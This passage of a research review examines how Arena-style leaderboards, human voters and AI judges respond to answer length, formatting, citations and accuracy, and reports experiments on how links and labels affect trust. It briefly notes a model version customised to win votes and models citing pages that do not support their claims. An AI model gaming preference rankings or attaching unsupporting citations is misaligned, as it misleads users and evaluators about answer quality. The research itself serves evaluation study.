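The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped that assumption, the model estimated that 10% of users mildly prefer lower-scoring answers. Both versions fit the votes about equally well, so it's unclear from the votes which is right. Some people may also prefer lower-scoring answers because they like the simplifications or bold claims that reduce the score, rather than because they like falsehood.

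A third version sorts users into three groups and predicts votes better than the other two. It gives 35% of users a weight near zero, 48% about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% a weight 5.3 times the average. If the penalty for a 7 stays near 0.29, the middle group would choose a perfect answer over a 7 about 51% of the time, and the last group about 82%. Almost no users would then resemble the "average voter" behind the 57%.

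This bears on whether each Arena vote slightly favours accuracy or a minority of votes follow it closely. The three-group version supports the second explanation, but only indirectly, because it relies on the pattern of choices across different voters and prompts instead of repeated votes on the same pair. Arena links few votes to the same person, and the estimates ignore those links. The percentages of "users" could therefore equally be percentages of voting occasions. Someone might check the answer to a tax question carefully, then vote on a poem minutes later without thinking about accuracy.

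A person with a low weight on accuracy may still care about the truth but have missed the errors. If the judge is mistaken, even a careful voter will seem to ignore accuracy.

Voters' tastes in presentation vary at least as much, and they differ most over links. The average voter slightly favours a table, but 42% prefer an answer without one. Likewise, 46% dislike emoji, though only 9% prefer shorter answers.

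### Three reasons for caution

Errors by the judge probably make accuracy look less important than it is. Length can be measured exactly by counting tokens, but GLM 5.2 and the second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, placed only 81% of answers in the same accuracy band, and their scores differed by 1.2 points on average. Careless voting shrinks the estimates for both accuracy and length, but judge error mainly affects the estimate for accuracy, so it distorts the comparison between them.

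If judge error had halved the estimates, the true penalty for a 7 would be 0.58, and a perfect answer would beat it 64% of the time instead of 57%. The longer answer in the example would no longer be favored, since it would win only 45% of the time, or 49% with its table. The finding that people usually reject very bad answers is more reliable, because when both judges put the two answers in different bands, they agreed on which was better 91% of the time.

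Some judge errors could work in the opposite direction, if confident wording sways both the judge and the voters. Arena (2026) found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers. GLM 5.2 is too new to have written any of the answers it scored. But because it is so new and saw only the prompt and the answer, it may have marked down answers from 2024 that were correct at the time.

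Voting on Arena is voluntary. By June 2026, the site had collected more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations (Arena, 2026), although many of those conversations were probably with a single model, where there is nothing to vote on. Fradkin and colleagues have to assume that people's tastes don't depend on which pairs they choose to vote on. If people skip the vote when they can't tell which answer is right, the data overstate how well Arena's visitors judge accuracy. People who visit to try new models may also have less reason to check answers than people using a chatbot for work.

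The models are also old. The newest were competing in July 2025, and by autumn 2026 Arena's leaderboards included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models make fewer large errors. In a separate set of ten models' answers to Arena prompts, with most of the models released in 2025, 82% of answers scored 7 or higher, compared with 69% in the voting data. If tastes stayed the same, style would decide more votes as models improved, because fewer answers would contain errors large enough to lose votes. But people may have become more demanding or started to ask harder questions.

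### What the estimates imply for leaderboards

A leaderboard can still pick out the more accurate models. Across 106 models, the average accuracy score had a correlation of 0.66 with an index of seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which suggests that the judge was measuring something real. But the index accounts for less than half of the variation in average accuracy on Arena's prompts, so a model's test results are only a rough guide to how accurately it answers those prompts.

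They are a much poorer guide to any particular answer. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the other 91% was between answers from the same model. Among the 20 most common models, average accuracy ranged from 6.5 to 8.8.

With the coefficients above, it is possible to work out how easily length could hide a gap of nearly that size. Suppose model X answers 80% of questions perfectly and model Y 50%, independently of each other, and both score 3 on the rest. Their averages are 8.6 and 6.5. If their answers are otherwise alike, X wins 59% of comparisons with a voter of average tastes. If Y writes answers three times as long, X wins

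0.40 × 0.71 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.50.

The three terms cover the questions where only X is right, where both are right or both are wrong, and where only Y is right. X's share of correct answers is 30 percentage points higher, but the length of Y's answers cancels that advantage in the votes, and collecting more votes would not restore it.

Better test scores still predict more votes after adjusting for accuracy and style. Without that adjustment, ten extra points on the index go with a gain of 0.25 in a chatbot's strength. The adjustment reduces the gain to 0.11, so about half of the advantage seems to come from answers that are more accurate or better presented. The rest comes from things none of the measures captured, possibly including errors that voters noticed and the judge missed.

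A single ranking also hides disagreement between users. In a simulation with the ten models, Fradkin and colleagues found that the best model for 53% of users was different from the best model for the average user. They then had a program choose the answer that best suited each user and prompt. The choice model predicted that these answers would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65% of the time, though no one voted on them. The models the program chose averaged 63 on the test index, compared with 70 for Gemini. A company can therefore use votes like these to give people answers they like more from models that do worse on tests.

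### Arena's correction for style

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction in August 2024 for length and three kinds of formatting: headers, bold text and lists. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the method adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model and ranks models by the strength that remains. It measures differences in length relative to the total:

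$$z=\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500 by this measure (0.02), while 40 is much longer than 20 (0.33).

Length mattered far more than formatting. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the analysis to emoji and tone. The coefficient for length was 0.238, while the largest for any kind of formatting was 0.029. Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

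An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the extended ranking. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version to the site and changed its rules for model providers.

In April 2026, Arena was still publishing its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. The search ranking has defaulted to uncorrected votes since August 2025, when Arena noticed that style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company.

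Votes still don't measure accuracy after Arena removes the effect of style. Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality, for example when a long answer explains its reasoning step by step, and Arena's formula contains no accuracy score to separate the two. Fradkin, Si and Zervas held judged accuracy constant and still estimated a coefficient of 0.39 for length, so at least part of what Arena removes is unrelated to correctness as the judge saw it, though it may still reflect completeness.

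The best test of whether such corrections help comes from Compar:IA, a similar voting site that the French government runs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes and adjusted the ranking for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure. With the other features held constant, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, and a more varied vocabulary raised it to about 54%. Length raised it to only 52%, but the study measures length differences on a different scale from the Arena analysis, so this doesn't contradict the 60% found there.

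The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both. *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller study with ten models and 795 votes, found a similar result. The correlation between its human ratings and test results was 0.73 without a style correction and 0.72 with one. Models with longer answers also kept most of their advantage.

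Small errors would have little influence on the ranking even after a perfect correction for style. If every model wrote at the same length and in the same format, a perfect answer would still beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. Giving such errors more weight in a ranking requires information from outside the votes.

In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking for text and search that combines votes with a separate measure of factuality. Arena explained that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may miss errors. The measure uses a random sample of comparisons and counts a claim as true if credible sources on the internet support it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). The resulting order depends on how much weight Arena gives to factuality, which the votes can't determine. At launch, the option was off by default, in a menu called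 "Corrections".

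## Citations in the votes of the public and of researchers

Voters who can't tell whether an answer is right could look at its sources. Chatbots that search the web usually link their claims to pages, and two voting platforms have collected thousands of votes on such answers. On Search Arena, where anyone can vote, answers gained about as much from citations unrelated to their claims as from citations that supported them. On SciArena, where the voters were researchers, supporting citations were associated with more votes, and citations that didn't support the claims with fewer. The researchers' expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the platforms also differ in several other ways.

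### Public votes on answers with links

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a separate tab on the Arena site. Visitors asked a question, and two anonymous models searched the web and answered it. Before voting, visitors could click the citations in the text or open a list of references. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first seven weeks, which produced 24,069 conversations with 11,650 people and 12,652 votes. Visitors asked for a specific fact in only 19% of the prompts. In most of the others, they wanted something broader, such as an analysis, a recommendation or a summary of several sources.

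Answers with more citations won more often. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead should win 55% of the time against an otherwise equal one. A unit is a normalised difference between the two answers, not one extra citation. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to 58%. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena found that the number of citations still mattered after adjusting for length and the kinds of website cited.

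The kind of website cited had smaller effects. The coefficient was 0.073 for citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow and −0.071 for citing Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. One voter who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet and had more recent information. Voters may therefore have had good reason to prefer answers that didn't cite Wikipedia in some cases.

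The site did randomise one feature, the citation format, showing each answer in either its provider's own style or a standard one. Arena's early analysis found a slight preference for the standard style (0.044), and the later one found no significant effect.

### Matching claims to the pages they cite

To test whether voters responded to the quality of citations, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request. They downloaded more than 20,000 cited documents and excluded samples where they could not retrieve a page. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into pairs of a claim and the page cited for it, then classified each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of these labels. The researchers counted the pairs of each kind in every answer and added the three counts to the Bradley–Terry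 model.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. An answer one unit ahead on supporting citations should therefore win 57.1% of the time, and an answer equally far ahead on irrelevant citations 56.8%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers read some of the irrelevant cases and found that models had invented a connection to the page, cited something only loosely related, or drawn a conclusion slightly different from the page's. Most voters would probably have had to open the page to notice these problems.

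Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but the sample is too small to be sure. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is common in this kind of analysis, one estimated from 800 votes has a standard error of at least 0.07. The true gap between the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations could then be as large as 0.2 and still be consistent with their result. The finding on contradicting citations is even weaker, because a penalty of 0.15 would be statistically significant in at most six out of ten samples of this size. Voters may well dislike contradicting citations.

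Length could also explain part of the result. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and the published description of this step lists only the three counts as features, not length. Voters who liked long answers and never looked at a link could produce positive coefficients for both supporting and irrelevant citations.

More citations can also indicate a wider search and a better answer. In a separate test on the ordinary Arena site, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and hid the citations. Neither version had a significant advantage across all 544 comparisons, but voters preferred the version with search when they had asked for a fact (p = 0.012). Since they couldn't see the citations, they presumably liked what the search had added to the text.

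### Agreement with experts and with an answer key

Miroyan and colleagues see a vote as the opinion of the only person who knows what the question was for, not as proof that the winning answer is correct. To check that people were not voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

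The agreement between users and experts is not evidence that the votes followed accuracy, because both groups may have been drawn to the same long, heavily cited answers. If every pair had one better answer, and the two groups picked it equally often and made their mistakes independently, 68% agreement would mean that each group chose the better answer 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

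Accuracy seems to explain little of how systems rank on Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the systems 500 short factual questions with known answers from the SimpleQA test. All ten answered between 89% and 93% correctly, but their win rates on Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest win rate and GPT-4o mini the lowest, although GPT-4o mini did slightly better on the test (91.2% compared with 90.6%). The gap in win rates was just as wide on requests for facts and factual summaries.

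The systems differed much more in presentation than in accuracy on SimpleQA. In Arena's early analysis, OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources, at 2 to 2.5 per answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers nearly twice as long as most models from OpenAI and Perplexity. But SimpleQA is easy for a model with a search engine, so the systems may have differed more in accuracy on the questions people actually asked.

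### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

The 20,832 votes on SciArena come from 102 researchers, all graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications and some experience with AI literature tools. They had an hour of training before voting and cast an average of about 200 votes each, compared with about one per user on Search Arena.

The number of citations had little effect on these voters' choices. Zhao and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.039, a difference of about one percentage point in win rate. They then had OpenAI's o4-mini label the citations in 3,000 randomly chosen comparisons. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, so an answer one unit ahead on them should win 54% of the time. Irrelevant and contradicting citations, grouped together, had a coefficient of −0.154, which corresponds to a win rate of 46%. These opposite effects may explain why the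 total number of citations made so little difference.

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Any visitor | 102 researchers with an hour of training |
| Votes collected | 12,652 | 20,832 |
| Sources | Each system searched the web itself | Both models received the same 30 extracts from papers |
| Sample with labelled citations | About 800 conversations | 3,000 votes |
| Coefficient for number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
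| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, combined with contradicting |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The platforms use different units, so only the signs are directly comparable. For unsupported citations the signs are opposite (0.273 and −0.154), and the difference is probably too large to be chance, even with samples of this size.

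### More varied sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They kept only votes with a clear winner in which both answers had at least one citation. They did not check whether the citations supported the claims, but they did separate the number of citations from the variety of sources. The number includes repeated citations of the same paper. Variety is the entropy of the sources,

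$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2. An answer that cites the same four papers twice each also has a variety of 2, although it has eight citations instead of four. If all the citations go to one paper, the variety is 0.

Researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in source variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.78 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.55 points. The estimate for variety is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 3.51. The analysis adjusted for the models that wrote the answers, the age of the sources, the length of each answer and how much of its content the other answer lacked. Such extra content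 raised the chance of winning by 4.21 points, while length and the age of the sources had no significant effect.

The effect of citation count can change sign because answers with more citations usually cite more papers. Suppose each additional paper adds 3 percentage points to an answer's chance of winning, and each additional citation subtracts 1 because it clutters the text. One answer cites four papers once each. Another cites eight papers, two of them twice, for a total of ten citations. The second answer gains 12 points for its four additional papers and loses 6 for its six additional citations, so it is 6 points ahead.

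When two answers cite the same papers, any extra citations are repeats, and each one subtracts a point. Someone who looked only at the number of citations would conclude instead that each extra one adds a point.

In the SciArena data, variety seems to explain only part of the change. If an analysis leaves out variety, the estimate for the number of citations also includes the effect of variety multiplied by the correlation between the two. Even a perfect correlation would only raise the estimate from −3.55 to −1.77, while the original coefficient was equivalent to about +1. Other differences between the analyses presumably account for the rest. For example, Hou and colleagues excluded answers with no citations, which researchers may have tended to reject, and adjusted for extra content, which often needs extra citations.

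Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, judged by 31 PhD-level annotators. More variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, while more citations lowered it by 6.5 points and mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1. But every comparison was between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. If the annotators preferred one model for other reasons, the estimates could reflect that preference rather than the effect of its citation habits.

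### How AI judges respond to citations

Developers often use AI judges in place of human voters, so Hou and colleagues also had four models judge the SciArena pairs. The models could read the answers but not open the sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

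| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.78* | −3.55* | −1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.47* | −2.07* | +10.13* |
| Gemma 3 | +5.15* | +1.41 | +11.07* |
| Qwen 3 | +6.18* | −0.44 | +9.35* |
| Skywork Critic | +7.04* | −12.82* | −0.04 |

All four models favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork Critic, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, penalised extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers. The other three strongly preferred longer answers, but the researchers did not. A developer who replaced the researchers with any of these models would therefore reward different citation habits, and which habits would depend on the model.

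Hou and colleagues also tested the judges by damaging the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the judges. A wrong link would probably hinder a reader checking a claim more than a wrong year would. The judges also penalised incorrect past years more than future years, although a future year is obviously wrong.

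### Whether expertise explains the difference

Researchers have some advantages in judging citations. They are used to reading references, and SciArena shows the author and year in the text, so people who know the field may recognise an unsuitable paper without opening it. But neither platform had experts and lay users vote on the same answers under the same conditions.

Training alone could have made a difference, since an hour of instruction may lead people to pay attention to citations however much they know about the subject. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further and warned their 105 expert annotators not to assume that a draft with many citations covered the literature well. The systems' ranking for overall usefulness correlated slightly more strongly with their ranking for structure (0.99) than with their ranking for coverage (0.90). The experts may have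 looked beyond the number of citations because of their expertise or because of the warning.

The questions also differed. About a third of SciArena's questions ask for an explanation of a scientific concept, and roughly another quarter ask about the current state of a field. Citations to papers are central to a good answer to such questions, but they matter less in advice on how to fix a computer. Even within Search Arena, citation count had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. The type of question can therefore change the effect of citations even if the voters' expertise stays the same.

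SciArena also removes bold text, lists and other formatting, and moves citations to the end of a sentence or clause. With less formatting, voters may pay more attention to the content and its sources.

The two models in each SciArena comparison also work from the same 30 extracts, so a wider search can't explain why one answer has more citations, as it can on Search Arena. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its Search Arena comparisons when set to retrieve a large amount of web content, and 57.6% on the medium setting. The larger setting produced more citations, but it also gave the model more material to write from.

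Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together as unsupported, but this probably explains less of the change of sign. If researchers liked irrelevant citations as much as the public did, and a fifth of the combined group were contradictions, contradicting citations would need a coefficient of about −1.9 to bring the combined coefficient down to −0.154. An answer one unit ahead on contradictions would then win only 13% of the time. Grouping could therefore explain the change of sign by itself only if contradictions were common or researchers penalized them extremely heavily.

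To separate the effect of expertise from these other differences, a study would need lay people and experts to judge the same answers with the same instructions. Experiments that assign citations at random and studies of physicians can each remove some of the differences.

### Supported claims and correct answers

All the results for human voters in these datasets are correlations, as both Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody changed only the citations in an answer to see how the votes changed. The analyses also include no data on whether voters opened the sources. The researchers on SciArena may have checked the citations and voted against answers with bad ones, or they may have disliked something else about those answers, such as vague or muddled writing.

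A voter who reliably rewards supporting citations may still not be rewarding accuracy, because a citation counts as supporting if the source agrees with the claim, even if both are wrong. If a website wrongly listed the Gaokao as taking place on the last weekend of June, an answer that repeated the mistake and linked to the site would have a supporting citation. An answer that gave the correct date but linked to a page of university rankings would have an irrelevant one. Claims without citations receive no label, even if they are false.

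Neither team graded the answers in its voting data for correctness, so the votes can't show how often irrelevant citations helped a wrong answer beat a correct one, or how often researchers chose a well-sourced answer that was wrong.

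## Randomized tests of real, random and invented citations

Two experiments from March and April 2024 tested the effect of links by assigning them at random without changing the text of the answers. In both, links raised trust somewhat. Their results differ on whether people trust an answer less when its links are useless.

### Links taken from other people's questions

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each typed ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. After reading each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

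The site randomly assigned each participant to see answers with no links, one link or five. It found the links by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. For some participants, it then replaced them with links it had found for other people's questions. Both kinds of link appeared as a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant hovered the mouse over it.

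Trust averaged 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five is not statistically significant. But each participant saw only one version, so people with one link had no reason to think it was too few, whereas the Search Arena voters who favoured answers with more citations could compare two answers side by side.

After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones. This implies that random links raised trust by 0.13 points compared with no links. The raw averages suggest an increase of about 0.25, because answers with links of either kind scored 0.41 higher than answers without.

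Ding and colleagues conclude that even random links raise trust. However, they directly compared only answers without links and answers whose random links people had checked, and they found no significant difference in trust (7.73 and 7.55).

Like the tests in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, the analysis treats one person's repeated responses as independent. The benefit of having links would stay significant up to a correlation of about 0.44 between one person's ratings, but the difference between relevant and random links would stop being significant at only 0.16. The true correlation could easily be that high, since some people rate everything highly.

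### Too few checks to explain the difference

Participants checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, about 10%. Of the 197 people who saw links, 83 checked at least once. Checking was more common with five links (59 of 101 people) than with one (24 of 96). Even these figures are high estimates, because "checking" meant hovering over a link to see its address, which people could do without reading the page.

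Random links lowered trust by 0.27 points, which is hard to explain because people checked only one answer in ten and could not tell random links from relevant ones without hovering over them. If the whole difference came from the checked answers, random links would have to lower trust in those answers by about 2.7 points. But trust in checked answers with random links averaged only 0.6 points lower than trust in all answers with links.

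Ding and colleagues found no significant change in ratings after a check, so there is little evidence that an irrelevant address also made people trust later answers less. Much of the 0.27 may therefore be a chance difference between the groups.

### Why checkers reported less trust

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take their theory from the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued that to trust someone is partly to stop monitoring them. On this view, people check an answer because they already doubt it, although the paper's description of "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations" sounds as if checking reduced trust.

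Doubt alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose people read 100 answers. They find 80 plausible, give each a rating of 9, and check four of them. They find the other 20 doubtful, give each a rating of 5, and check six. The ten checked answers average 6.6 and the 90 unchecked ones about 8.4, even though no one changed a rating because of a check.

To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to choose at random which answers people check. The effect would probably depend on what people found, since a page that confirmed the answer could raise their trust.

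### The same text with references, highlighting or feedback

A larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested references alongside several other features. Its 4,927 participants matched the US adult population fairly closely in age, gender and ethnicity. Aral, Li and Zuo, two of whom ran the experiment, still cited it as a preprint in *The Rise of AI Search* (February 2026).

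Each participant read answers to the same nine search queries. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others were about inflation, jobs lost to AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results, and every group read the same wording.

One group saw the plain text and knew that AI had written it. Another saw it laid out like an ordinary Google result, and the researchers told them that it did not come from AI. The other four groups knew it was AI text and saw one addition each:

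- clickable references
- coloured highlighting that showed how certain some of the statements were
- a short introduction to how AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses
- a line giving the percentage of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful

After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust rating is the average of these five scores, with the bias score reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

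The table gives the effects in points on the seven-point scale. Asterisks mark effects that remained significant when the researchers compared them with the results of 500 random reshuffles of the groups.

| Version | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14* |
| References | Plain AI answer | +0.09* | +0.12* |
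| Uncertainty highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.16* | −0.18* |
| Explanation of AI search | Plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| User feedback | Plain AI answer | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| One invalid reference | Valid references only | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted | Both kinds highlighted | −0.34* | −0.49* |
| Negative feedback | Positive feedback | −0.21* | −0.29* |

References increased trust only slightly, equivalent to one participant in eleven giving a rating one point higher. Relative to the variation in ratings, the effect was less than half the size of the one in Ding and colleagues' experiment. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries, which were about AI and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation.

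A smaller study, *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), analysed ratings from 66 liberals and conservatives who read screenshots of chatbot answers on political subjects such as abortion and gun laws. Citations again made no significant difference to the ratings, but a study of this size would probably miss an effect of 0.09 points.

User feedback seems to have no effect in the table because the effects of positive and negative feedback cancelled out. The figures imply that positive feedback raised trust by roughly 0.1 points, about as much as references did. Yet the feedback percentages were random numbers, from 65 to 95 for positive feedback and from 5 to 35 for negative.

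The highlighting gave readers some information, because green marked statements with valid references and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers showed both colours and others only orange. The researchers report that both versions reduced trust, but the orange-only version caused most of the reduction. If it made up between a third and a half of the answers, the version with both colours changed trust by less than 0.05 points.

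Lower trust may have been the right response to claims with conflicting evidence. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it's unclear from the experiment whether they doubted the orange statements in particular or disliked seeing warnings.

### Education and experience

References raised trust more among people with less education and among those who did not work in technology. They also had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans. According to the preprint's discussion, people with less experience of generative AI were also more susceptible, but its results show no significant difference by how often people used it.

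The effect of the explanation of AI search did vary with experience. People who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading the explanation, even though it warned of misinterpreted sources and bias. It also made people with less education more willing to share the answers. But the researchers examined many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Whether people penalize bad links

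To test invalid references, Aral and colleagues at MIT replaced one reference in each of seven of the nine answers. The new link was broken in five answers and opened an irrelevant page in two. They describe such references as "incorrect or hallucinated", and a broken link does resemble an invented source that leads nowhere.

The invalid references lowered trust by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.01, so they removed at most about half of the benefit of having references. The result for irrelevant pages alone is much less certain because it comes from only two answers. It is consistent with a loss of trust larger than the whole benefit.

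The faults were harder to notice than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where all of an answer's links were random and hovering over one revealed an unrelated address. Here, the researchers replaced only one reference per answer, and a broken link looks normal until someone clicks it.

The MIT participants could follow the links, but they can't have done so often. People with references made about 0.3 more clicks per answer than people without them, and spent six seconds longer on each answer. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, that is about one for every three answers, and many would have led to valid references. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but those who saw an invalid reference in it did not trust it significantly less.

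The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. If hardly anyone discovers that a link is bad, the link should have little effect on average trust, as the MIT experiment found. The larger penalty in Ding and colleagues' data may come partly from the visible addresses, but participants made too few checks to account for most of it. Neither experiment shows that people are indifferent to bad links they notice.

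The experiments also had different results on whether people check answers they trust. In the MIT data, people who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more, whereas Ding and colleagues found fewer checks on trusted answers. The MIT figure is a poor measure of checking because it includes every click on the page, even those on the rating scales.

### How often people open sources in ordinary use

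People seem to check sources even less often when no one has asked them to judge an answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only clicks on the first three sources and collected the search pages in April, by which time some of the overviews may have changed. People also clicked ordinary results in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. This difference is only a correlation, although it remained after adjusting for the length and form of the query.

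People asked to judge accuracy don't necessarily open sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references. With only 12 students, the differences between systems are unreliable.

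*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of displaying sources, including collapsible lists and a sidebar, in an experiment with 394 people. People hovered over sources much more when the display made them more visible, but they rarely clicked on them in any version.

Checking every source would also take a long time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. Only 327 Overviews cited no sources, and the rest cited 8.5 on average. In a broader set of searches, Aral and colleagues found references in 50% of AI answers about Covid and 92% of those on other subjects. When nearly every answer has links, their presence does little to help readers decide which answers to trust.

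### What happens when the answer is wrong

Adding links did not change the text's accuracy, so greater accuracy does not explain the extra trust. But neither experiment varied whether the answers were correct, so neither can show whether links make people better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Ding and colleagues did not grade the answers to their participants' questions, so they could not determine whether links changed how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose 80% of answers are correct and links raise average trust by 0.4 points. If links raise trust in every answer by 0.4 points, people's ability to tell the two apart is unchanged. The same average increase would result if links raised trust in correct answers by 0.5 points and in wrong ones not at all, which would improve that ability, or if they raised trust in correct answers by 0.25 points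 and in wrong ones by a full point, which would worsen it.

Two of the nine answers in the MIT experiment contained mistakes from Google's system. One of these, on fighting inflation, included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. References still raised trust in this answer significantly. The experiment didn't include a corrected version, so it's unclear whether references would have raised trust in a correct answer more.

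The experiments also did not measure reliance, although other research has found that sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers. Links may help more when people can see what is wrong without opening them.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, ran a related test with pairs of answers, one of which was better supported or more complete. Participants said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful information about its quality. For example, a note might say that one answer had "no traceable origin", while the other came with supporting passages. Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 with it.

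That is a much larger change than either experiment with links produced, but the study had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted when they saw the same pair again with a note about its weaknesses. In addition, the better answer was not necessarily correct.

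## Labels that say an answer is verified, sourced or confident

Readers have to check a linked source themselves, and most don't. A label such as "verified" or "high confidence" offers them the result of a check instead. This could help people who never open a source, but only if somebody did the check well, and nobody can tell that from the label alone. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, a confidence label that wasn't based on anything affected how accurate an answer seemed about as much as whether the answer was correct.

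### What people say about checking

Before running the experiment, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults from a YouGov panel who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other people had written online. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

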